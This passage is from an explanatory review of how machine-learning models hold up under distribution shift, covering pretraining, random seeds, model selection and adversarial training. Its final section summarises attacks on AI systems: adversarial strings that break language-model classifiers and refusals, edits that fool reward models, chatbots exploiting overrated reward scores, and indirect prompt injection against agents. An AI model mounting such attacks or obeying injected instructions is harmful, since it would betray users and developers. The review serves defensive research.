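| All four sources | 10× | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| All four sources, plus more from YFCC | 20× | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 categories | 10× | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-21K and ImageNet | 100× | 93.9% | 53.8% |

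Trained on 2.4 million pictures, this ordinary classifier was about as robust as a CLIP model with the same image network trained on 400 million, though only on these 100 categories. The gains shrank as the training set grew, from 9 points for the first doubling to 5 for the last. Each larger set also added pictures from another source, so these gains don't measure the effect of quantity alone.

The rows for the full ImageNet sets show that the training mixture has a large effect. With the same number of training pictures, the network trained on four sources was nearly 5 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the one trained on all of ImageNet, but 15 points more accurate on shifted ones. Neither network size nor ordinary accuracy can explain that difference. But only about a tenth of the ImageNet pictures showed the 100 categories in the test, so the four-source network also had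 many more relevant examples.

Feuer and colleagues object to the claim that data explains nearly everything. They compared more than 650 published models and found that some recent architectures trained only on ImageNet were far more robust than older ones. On sketches, VGG-16, an older network, had an accuracy of 25.1%, while a recent one reached 55%. They acknowledge that such a survey can't control for everything that changed between models, and warn that trends among low-accuracy models, like those Fang and colleagues trained, may not persist at high accuracy.

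### Model size and training data varied together

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, came close to the ideal experiment of training several sizes of model under several regimes. They pretrained a small and a large network on between 1 million and 13 million pictures from ImageNet-21K, for different lengths of time, and fine-tuned all of them on ImageNet. For the large network, moving from the least data and training to the most cut the number of errors on shifted pictures by 20–30%. Using the large network instead of the small one cut the number by 5–20%, and this benefit generally grew with more data and longer training. Longer training on too little data could make the large network worse.

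These figures show the total benefit of scale under shift, including any improvement that came through higher ordinary accuracy. The study gives no figure for how much of the benefit was effective robustness. Since all the pictures in this comparison came from ImageNet-21K, the result is stronger evidence for larger training runs than for better-chosen data.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues), the other large study of 2020, varied the training of its networks as well as their size. It tested them on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions built for the study. A ResNet-50, with 25.5 million parameters, got 63.9% of the renditions wrong, while a ResNet-152, with 60 million, got 58.7% wrong. Training the ResNet-50 on distorted copies of its training pictures along with the originals cut its error to 53.2%, below that of the larger network. Its error on ordinary pictures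 of the same categories hardly changed (7.9% before and 8.0% after), so the gain didn't come from higher in-distribution accuracy.

This is a clear case of how a network was trained mattering more than its size, but the pattern didn't hold for every shift. The standard network had an error rate of 27.2% on photographs of North American shopfronts and 56.7% on French ones. The best distortion method only reduced the French figure to 55.4%. On photographs of clothing taken from new angles and distances, neither larger networks nor training on distorted pictures helped much beyond their effect on ordinary accuracy.

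### What fine-tuning removes

A developer who wants the highest ImageNet score usually fine-tunes a pretrained model on ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after each pass through the fine-tuning data and found that it peaked partway through, then declined. By the end, none was left on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks without pretraining never had significant effective robustness.

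The models' accuracy on shifted images kept rising, but so did their accuracy on ordinary images, until they did no better under shift than other models with the same ordinary accuracy.

Larger models and larger pretraining sets gave higher peaks in effective robustness. A Google model pretrained on JFT and tested on ImageNet categories without fine-tuning had as much effective robustness as CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. It had never trained on captions, which supports the view that language wasn't the cause of CLIP's robustness.

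At their peak, these models also differed from standard classifiers in which pictures were hard for them. All the standard models in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures, but one JFT model got about a tenth of those right. Once that model was fully fine-tuned, the overlap between its mistakes and theirs returned to normal. The toy model behind the straight line assumes a single scale of difficulty for all classifiers. Broad pretraining seems to give a model a different scale, which fine-tuning gradually replaces.

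Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve pretrained models' effective robustness during fine-tuning and failed. One possible explanation for the loss was that the model forgets its pretraining. A network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the original category labels didn't help, and neither did changing when the model saw the harder examples. In the wildlife experiments, however, pretrained networks stayed close to their higher line throughout fine-tuning.

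### Robustness or familiarity

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same network without that pretraining. This 33-point gain is far larger than any they got from using a bigger network or training on distorted pictures. On ordinary pictures of the same categories, the error fell only from 6.2% to 4.1%.

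But Hendrycks and colleagues doubted whether ImageNet-R was still a shift for this network. ImageNet's collectors were instructed to take only photographs, so renditions such as paintings and drawings are unfamiliar to a model trained on it. Instagram users, however, post a lot of art. The network may have learned to recognise objects in any style, or it may have seen so many drawings of dogs in pretraining that the ones in the test were already familiar. The researchers said they could not tell which without examining the Instagram pictures.

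The paper's other pretraining result suggests that robustness comes from familiarity with the styles tested. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million pictures, reduced its error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%. If broad data taught a general ability to handle new styles, ten times the usual amount should have reduced the error more. The comparison with the Instagram result isn't clean, because the Instagram set was about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K and the network was different.

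Feuer and colleagues ran a related test on a CLIP-style model. They removed every YFCC picture whose caption contained the name of an ImageNet category, which left about 10 million of the 15 million pictures. Accuracy on the 100 categories fell from 74.1% to 32.9%. The smaller dataset seems unlikely to explain such a drop, so the model depended heavily on having seen pictures captioned with those names. This shows that zero-shot models need familiar categories, or at least familiar words for them, but the test didn't examine whether they need familiar styles.

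There is also evidence that familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining on pictures of inanimate objects made networks better at recognising animals in pictures from new wildlife cameras, and even pretraining on fractals helped a little. The distortions that improved the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R made its training pictures more varied in texture without adding new paintings or sculptures. In these cases, the network must have learned something that carries over to pictures unlike those in its training set.

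A more basic difficulty is that effective robustness, the measure of CLIP's advantage, treats ImageNet accuracy as in-distribution accuracy. That is correct for a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has an advantage on ImageNet test pictures that it lacks on others. Zero-shot CLIP was trained on neither ImageNet nor the shifted sets, so it has no such advantage to lose. This may explain part of its smaller drop in accuracy, and would also fit the finding that effective robustness disappears as a model is fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP is still more accurate on shifted pictures than ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, which is useful.

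A more direct test of familiarity would be to remove all pictures resembling the test pictures from the pretraining set, retrain the model, and measure how much of the gain remains. Judging by the results from Instagram and ImageNet-21K, familiarity probably explains most of the very large gain on renditions, while more general learning explains some of the smaller gains elsewhere. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who knows that users will submit drawings, since training on drawings works either way, but it matters for conditions that nobody anticipated. If the gain comes from familiarity, it won't extend to conditions missing from the training data, and outsiders can't find out which those are when the dataset is proprietary.

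### Which failures pretraining can repair

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separates two reasons why a model fails under shift. The new inputs may be unlike anything in the training data for its task, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. Or the training data may have contained a misleading clue, like the grass behind the cows. A model that relies on such a clue can fail even if every combination of animal and setting appeared in training. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with misleading clues.

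They begin with a simple linear classifier that has a weight for each input feature. Suppose that the training inputs vary in some directions and not in others, and call the space of directions in which they lie $W$. Training on the logistic loss changes the weights step by step, and each step is a weighted sum of training inputs. It can therefore never change the part of the weights perpendicular to $W$. If training starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, it ends at

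$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \text{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

where $w^{*}$ depends only on the training data, and the other term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W$. Pretraining supplies the starting weights, so it affects the classifier's answers only for inputs that lie outside $W$. For inputs within $W$, the fine-tuning data determines everything, including any bias it contains.

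This could also explain the pattern Andreassen and colleagues found. Partway through fine-tuning, the starting weights still have some influence on all inputs, but once training has converged, they influence only inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness vanished on the rebuilt ImageNet pictures, which closely resemble the originals, but some remained on renditions and on objects in unusual positions. Real networks aren't linear, so the formula suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it.

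Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on altered ImageNet pictures. Two of the tests used only familiar kinds of input. In one, a colour tint that had matched the category in training no longer did, and in the other, some categories became more common. Two other tests used unfamiliar inputs, either pictures with a tint that was absent from training or pictures turned upside down. Pretrained models, including CLIP, had close to no effective robustness in the first two tests and a substantial amount in the other two. Making the misleading tint stronger or weaker didn't change this. The tests used only one network architecture and size.

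Scale doesn't appear to remove the limit. The researchers also evaluated 55 published pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of the models had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none had more than 1.8 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

To stop a model from relying on a misleading clue, a developer has to change the training data for the task or use a training method designed to counter the bias. Cleaning a large dataset may cost too much, but a pretrained model needs fewer examples because it can already handle much of the variation a small dataset leaves out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, using just 64 pictures chosen to remove the misleading clue. It was more robust than a model fine-tuned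 on the entire original dataset.

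## Models with equal test scores that behave differently in use

Training can produce a different model each time, even when the training data, the network and the training method are fixed. It starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. The seed barely changes the test score, but it can change how the model performs on unfamiliar data. Some differences in reliability therefore come from neither capability nor any choice about training, and a developer can only find them by testing for them.

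### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The usual held-out test can't distinguish between these models, so which one the developer gets is arbitrary.

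Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ initially grows at the same rate as one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But about 23% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 40% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting algorithm returned depended on its starting value of $D$.

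Underspecification is a different problem from relying on a clue such as the grass behind cows. Training rewards using such a clue, so every retrained copy of the model should have the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In an underspecified pipeline, a model without the flaw can score just as well on the ordinary test, so the developer needs some other test to find it.

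### Retraining with a different seed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model several times, changing only the random seed or a similarly arbitrary choice. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests, in which they changed a particular feature of the inputs to see what each copy relied on.

For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that Google had pretrained on its JFT pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation in brackets. The distorted pictures are ImageNet test pictures with each distortion applied at its strongest level.

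| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The copies also disagreed more under shift. Two copies gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of the ordinary pictures from the same categories.

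The table is also good evidence that scale and broad pretraining help, though it can't separate their effects. BiT's accuracy on pixelated pictures was 36 points higher than ResNet-50's, a much larger gap than any choice of seed produced. But the larger model was still underspecified, and its copies varied more than the smaller model's on two of the distortions. All the BiT copies started from the same pretrained network, so the figures leave out any variation due to the pretraining seed.

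The language experiments did vary both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, five times, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. On the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test measured how closely a model's association of professions with men or women followed American employment statistics, although the model could answer from the sentences alone. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across these models, similar to the range of 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier research had found across quite different types of model. Models with the same pretraining tended to resemble each other, so fine-tuning hadn't removed the effect of the pretraining seed.

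On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the five pretrained copies' scores differed by up to 3.35 points. The scores of the top six models on the public leaderboard were closer together, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data. Someone comparing one copy of each model might therefore have attributed a difference to size or data when a new random seed could produce it.

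Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies' accuracy on the ordinary test ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, but it varied much more on most of the stress tests. In one stress test, the two sentences shared many words but the second didn't follow from the first. A copy's rank on this test had almost no correlation with its rank on the ordinary test (0.07). For sentences with spelling errors, the correlation was about 0.4, so the ordinary score was sometimes informative.

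The medical results are less clear-cut. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. The copies varied more on these pictures than on the ordinary test. The stated probabilities of two copies matched actual disease rates about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but one copy's matched better than the other's on the new type. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra variation (*p* = 0.007). Among copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type seemed to vary by more than chance (*p* = 0.03). The researchers describe this result as exploratory, and it needs a larger study.

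They also retrained a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. Fifteen copies, which differed in random seed and type of recurrent unit, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the ordinary test. The stress test moved every record to a different time of day and removed blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis. Hospitals take most routine samples in the morning and extra ones from patients who worry the staff, so the timing of a test partly reflects what the staff already suspect. The altered records lowered the scores and spread them further apart. In two copies that differed only in seed, the changes reversed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times in each copy. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test.

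Newer systems still have this problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes a speech language model that researchers adapted with six different seeds. The six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from the training source. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the version with the lowest error on the held-out recordings had the highest error there.

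Scale might reduce the influence of the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. Copies of a model first became more alike during training and then less alike. Copies of larger models became more alike again late in training, but copies of smaller ones never did. However, similar average predictions don't guarantee similar results on a stress test. Agreement was also less reliable for infrequent words, which may well become more common under a distribution shift.

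If copies of a model with the same training and test score differ in reliability, the developer can train several and keep the one that does best on a relevant stress test. Averaging the copies' predictions is less certain to help, because the average includes the bad ones. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements to the training or selection of a model, such as a requirement that it not depend on the time of day. But the copies' results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so the best copy on one test may be mediocre on another.

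### Choosing a model and the data for choosing it

Developers already choose among many models. To tune a network, they train it with dozens of combinations of settings, such as its width or the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters. They compare the results on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. In early stopping, they also measure validation performance during training and keep the version that did best, which may come from well before the end. They then use a separate test set to get the final score.

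Most developers draw the validation set at random from the same data as the training set, so they choose the model that does best in familiar conditions. Selecting a model is part of process, but tuning also determines the settings and length of training, so process and training regime overlap.

The way researchers select a model can make its training method look better than it is. Researchers in domain generalisation develop algorithms that learn from several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, in the hope that the model will also work on an unseen one, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) notes that these researchers selected their models in different ways, and some didn't report how. Some of them might have tuned their algorithm on the test data. A reader could then easily mistake the benefit of better tuning for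 that of a better algorithm.

They reran eight specialised algorithms and plain training, which minimises the errors on all the training data together. On each dataset, every method used the same network and was tried with 20 random combinations of settings for each test source. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks across seven datasets. They concluded that carefully implemented plain training matched the state of the art on all seven, so the specialised algorithms' claimed advantage disappeared when every method was tested under the same conditions.

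Plain training also beat the best earlier published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. This comparison is less even, because they used a larger network than most earlier work on two of the datasets and trained on altered copies of the pictures for three. Some of the improvement that researchers had sought from new algorithms may therefore have been available from a larger network and better-prepared data.

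### More data and larger networks under two validation sets

Rubachev and colleagues tested the choice of validation data directly, using tables in which each row is a case and each column a feature. Their eight datasets cover cooking times, delivery times, travel routes, weather, flight delays, bank fraud, a financial market and the relevance of search results. The validation and test rows come from later periods than the training rows in the first seven datasets, and from different queries in the search data. They also set aside rows from the training period as in-distribution validation and test sets for comparison. They increased the number of training rows from 10,000 to around ten million while keeping the features and test sets the same.

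#### What extra capacity was worth

The researchers trained 95,700 simple neural networks with about ten thousand to ten million parameters. For each network width and amount of data, they trained 100 networks with different settings and recorded a score every thousand steps. They could then select from the same runs twice, once with each validation set, and measure each choice on the matching test.

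On in-distribution tests, larger networks did better on almost every dataset, and their advantage grew with more training data. On shifted tests, more training data still helped, but larger networks brought little or no consistent gain. About 100,000 parameters were enough for the best shifted performance on most datasets. A developer looking only at the in-distribution results would conclude that a network up to a hundred times larger was worth using.

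#### When more data made performance worse

In the next experiment, Rubachev and colleagues tuned a neural network and LightGBM separately with each validation set. LightGBM builds boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers used the same training rows and number of tuning attempts in both conditions, and tested every resulting model on both test sets.

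When the validation data was shifted, performance on the shifted test generally improved or levelled off as the training set grew. On the weather data, the network's error fell from 1.665 with 10,000 rows to 1.443 with the full training set, and LightGBM's fell from 1.621 to 1.413.

When models were selected on in-distribution validation data, the results were similar for small training sets but began to diverge from around a million rows. On several datasets, adding rows kept improving the network's performance on in-distribution data but worsened it on shifted data. The effect was strongest for weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM was less sensitive, and when selected on in-distribution data it usually gained less from extra rows or got slightly worse.

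So the same extra data could help or harm, depending on how the developer selected the model. A plausible explanation is that a large training set contains enough examples for a network to learn fine details that hold only for the training period, and learning them improves its score on in-distribution validation. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came mainly from the choice of settings or from stopping training too late, because the validation set determined both. Shifted validation could also lower in-distribution performance, which makes it a poor choice for a developer who expects conditions to stay the same.

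#### Models without a selection step

Developers pretrain tabular foundation models on many tables, often artificial ones. A user then supplies labelled rows as part of the input, and the model uses them to make predictions without changing its parameters. The usual procedure therefore includes no tuning or early stopping, so users don't need a validation set to choose settings or a stopping point.

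These models also improved with more rows on many tasks, the newest ones more consistently. There were exceptions, and in those the larger model didn't always do better. The table shows the error on the shifted cooking-time test for three sizes of Kumo, a family of models from Nvidia.

| Model | 10,000 rows | 80,000 rows | 640,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo small | 0.4855 | 0.4829 | 0.4808 |
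| Kumo medium | 0.4854 | 0.4821 | 0.4823 |
| Kumo large | 0.4850 | 0.4825 | 0.4852 |

The large model was the best of the three with 10,000 rows and the worst with 640,000. The differences are at most about 1%, but they are bigger than the variation between repeated runs. On flight delays, the medium model got worse beyond 80,000 rows while the large one did not, so larger models don't always degrade more. Nvidia also pretrained the larger versions on more artificial tables, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

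A user can still put the validation rows into the input with the training rows. Rubachev and colleagues tried this with TabPFN 3.5, another foundation model, on three datasets in which they had strengthened the shift. For the weather data, they kept only the training rows from late spring, validated on June and tested on July. For flights, they trained on the pandemic months of 2020 and tested on 2024.

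Adding 5,000 to 40,000 validation rows to the input improved TabPFN's performance, and more rows helped more. But its performance on the shifted test still began to decline as the number of training rows grew. An ordinary network that used the validation rows for model selection stayed stable or improved. This suggests that showing a model some relevant examples doesn't replace using them to choose between models, at least for current systems of this kind. The researchers leave for future work the question of whether foundation models could treat validation rows differently from training rows.

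### When nobody has data from deployment

However, developers often can't get validation data that resembles deployment. If they could, the problem would be much easier, since they could also train on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define domain generalisation as the case where no data from the new source is available. They don't consider selecting models on such data a valid way to compare algorithms, and report results for it only as an "oracle" method.

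For seven of the eight tabular datasets, however, the validation rows came from an earlier period than the test rows. In the flight data, the training rows are from 2016 to 2022, the validation rows from 2023 and the test rows from 2024. Any airline with dated records could do the same by holding back its most recent year, though it couldn't then train on that year. The search data is closer to the oracle case, because its validation and test queries came from the same collection. The validation set also doesn't have to be large. In the experiment with stronger shifts, the ordinary network did about as well with 5,000 validation rows as with 40,000.

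Holding back recent data for validation works if the next change is like the last one. A validation set of flights from 2019 would have been a poor guide to flights in 2020. Holding back recent data also doesn't help a hospital that wants to install a system built elsewhere if the developer has only had data from one site.

A developer with data from several sites can use it to choose a model's settings. For each combination of settings, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave out each site in turn, train a model on the rest and test it on the missing site. They keep the combination with the best average score and retrain on all the sites. This assumes that a new site will differ from the old ones in roughly the way they differ from each other. A simpler method is to validate on random examples pooled from all the sites, which assumes that the new site is much like the old ones. *Direct-Effect Risk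 Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that models chosen by the simpler method often do badly on data from a new source, and suggests that misleading clues in the validation data are a major reason.

Developers can build stress tests without data from deployment. D'Amour and colleagues made theirs for the kidney model by altering records they already had. But the tester has to know which features to alter, and these vary so much between applications that the researchers recommend building tests for each one rather than relying on a standard benchmark. The kidney test depended on knowing when hospitals take routine blood samples, which no one could have learned from the model's ordinary test score.

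## Language models of different sizes and Go programs under attack

Deliberate attack is the hardest kind of distribution shift because an attacker can keep trying changes of any kind until one makes a particular model fail. The stress test for the kidney model, by contrast, altered features of patients' records that the researchers had thought of beforehand.

Researchers have tested whether more capable systems are more reliable under attack, using language models of many sizes and Go programs that play far better than any person. In both cases they also tried training the systems against the attacks.

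### Size without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on language models from two families. Pythia comes in ten sizes, all trained on the same public text, so it allows a fairly clean test of size. Qwen2.5 is much more capable, but its developers have not released the training data. The researchers gave each model a new output layer that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The resulting Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen model had about 14 billion.

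The six classification tasks were recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two chatbot replies, picking the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and judging which of two words is longer. The attacks added a short string, usually gibberish, to the text. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs a model handled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A model's ordinary mistakes therefore don't count against its robustness.

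On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Among the Qwen models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

Better performance on a task doesn't reliably bring resistance to attack on the same task. Accuracy on word length rose from about 88% for the smallest Pythia model to 96% for the largest, but the larger models were no harder to attack. The results on film reviews and spam do fit the idea that size improves robustness only where it makes a model better at the task. Ordinary accuracy on film reviews rose from about 86% to 95%, while on spam even the smallest model was already 98% accurate and had little left to gain.

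Howe and colleagues also tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on a generative task, in which the model should refuse harmful requests. The larger models were consistently harder to attack. The researchers think this is because the chat versions had already had safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. This explanation fits their other results, but they had no chat models without safety training for comparison.

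The attack success rate rose smoothly with the computation used, whatever the model's size. Larger models take more computation to attack because the attacker has to run the model many times while searching. The larger Pythia models also took more attempts, while the Qwen models took about the same number at every size.

### Training against the attack

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model, adds both successful and unsuccessful attempts to the training data with their correct labels, trains the model on that data, and repeats the process. In each round, Howe and colleagues made 200 new attacked examples and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the new ones, earlier attacked examples, and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary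 text usually stayed the same or improved.

On spam, where size alone had brought no consistent benefit, adversarial training using 0.001% as much computation as pretraining cut an attack's success rate against Pythia models from 50% to less than 10%. A spam filter of this kind would have gained much more from a few rounds of this training than from a larger model.

Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation, so they needed more computation in total. Large models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. A large model is therefore the better choice for a developer with few attacked examples, but a developer short of computing power could reach the same robustness with less computation by using a small model.

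### When the attack changes

A developer rarely knows which attack will come. Howe and colleagues therefore trained models against strings at the end of the text and then moved the strings elsewhere. When the string appeared nine-tenths of the way through, the large Pythia models kept most of their defence on the spam task, while the smaller ones improved slowly with more training or stopped improving. When it appeared at the start, no model of any size reliably kept its defence. (This last test was expensive, so they ran it with only one random seed.)

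This is the best evidence in the study that scale helps under distribution shift, since the larger models benefited more from the same training. But the benefit is narrow, because a person would find gibberish at the start of an email no harder to ignore than gibberish at the end.

Defences also transfer poorly between kinds of attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, against several attacks. One attack made simple edits, such as misspellings, until an irrelevant passage ranked first. Another inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and counted as a success if the passage's score rose. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after different kinds of training.

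| Training | Simple edits | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% | 21.1% |
| Against simple edits | 75.6% | 23.0% |
| Against insertions | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Against several attacks together | 80.8% | 0.3% |

Training the rerankers against one attack did not help them resist the other, but training against several attacks helped with both. This resembles the results for pretrained image models, where much of the apparent robustness to drawings may have come from drawings in the training data. None of the training in the table made the rerankers worse at ordinary searches.

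The measured benefit also depends heavily on how much effort the tester puts into the attack. Tamber and colleagues trained another search model against simple edits and attacked it at two levels of effort. The lower-effort attack succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 72% against the model without this training. The higher-effort attack succeeded 78% of the time, compared with nearly 100%. A company that had run only the lower-effort test might have released the model believing it had almost solved the problem. Evaluation is part of process, and here the choice of test changed the apparent result far more than most training choices would.

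### The cost of attack and defence

Since both sides can buy more success with more computation, Howe and colleagues asked who gains when both increase their spending. They measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against Pythia models on spam, after different amounts of adversarial training. If $D$ is the computation spent on defence and $A$ the computation needed for the attack, the relation is roughly

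$$A \propto D^{s}$$

The exponent $s$ was below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. If both sides increase their compute at the same rate, the attacker therefore succeeds more and more often. The exponent was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

However, larger models started from a better position, so after the same amount of adversarial training, attackers needed more compute against them. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attack would eventually take more compute than defence. That is possible, but it extrapolates well beyond the models they tested. Their comparison also leaves out some practical differences. A defender trains the model once, while these attacks need a new search for each text. On the other hand, an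 attacker may need only one success, so even a 2% success rate can be too high.

### Image models, reward models and agents

There is contrary evidence from image classifiers that size is a substantial help. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published models on six groups of altered pictures, including changes of colour, patterned overlays and artistic renditions. The average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images. Since larger models tend to have more training data, the researchers also fitted both factors together:

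$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})$$

Almost all of the apparent benefit of more images disappeared, while the benefit of size remained.

Some models did far better than their size and amount of data would predict. For the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures, the formula gives about 20%, but the actual rate was 10.3%. For a version of Swin with 198 million parameters, the formula gives about 30%, but the actual rate was 16.8%. That difference is as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale. Their figures only partly support this, because size had a strong effect and the averages for the three main types of training objective differed by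 less than seven points. The models also varied in many ways at once, so no one can tell which feature of DINOv2 or Swin helped.

The attacks in this study were also mild. They weren't tailored to a particular model's weaknesses, and some were ordinary distortions that a bad camera might produce. In that respect the results resemble the earlier ones on new photographs, where the performance of better models fell less. But the contrary evidence also includes several vision studies, cited by Howe and colleagues, in which deeper or wider networks resisted attacks designed to fool them.

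Zimmerli and colleagues found the same limits to adversarial training as the language studies did. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on pictures covered with patterned overlays. The model became much more robust to overlays with new shapes and rotations, and came close to human performance on one overlay it hadn't trained on. But the defence failed when the overlays had unfamiliar colours.

Larger reward models did not consistently resist attacks better than smaller ones. These models score a chatbot's answers during post-training so that the chatbot learns to give better ones. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which apparently had no adversarial training. In the first three attacks below, they edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one. In the last, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer to see whether its score rose.

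| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Word changes guided by the model's internals | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Natural-looking word changes | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserted sentences | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The largest model had about eight times as many parameters as the smallest but was no safer overall. The middle model was the hardest to fool by editing, and the largest was the easiest to fool with an inserted sentence. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest and the other two were built on different releases of Llama, Meta's family of language models.

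Training a chatbot can also amount to an attack on its reward model, even with no hostile person involved, because the chatbot earns more reward when it finds answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues trained some chatbots with ordinary reward models and others with reward models made more robust by adversarial training. Another language model compared the answers and favored the second group by only a few percentage points.

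The largest comparison of AI agents comes from a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead 13 leading models. They used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both highly capable and highly vulnerable. Something other than general capability must therefore account for most of the difference between these models. The correlation can't show what that is, because the models came from several developers. It is also imprecise, because it covers only 13 models.

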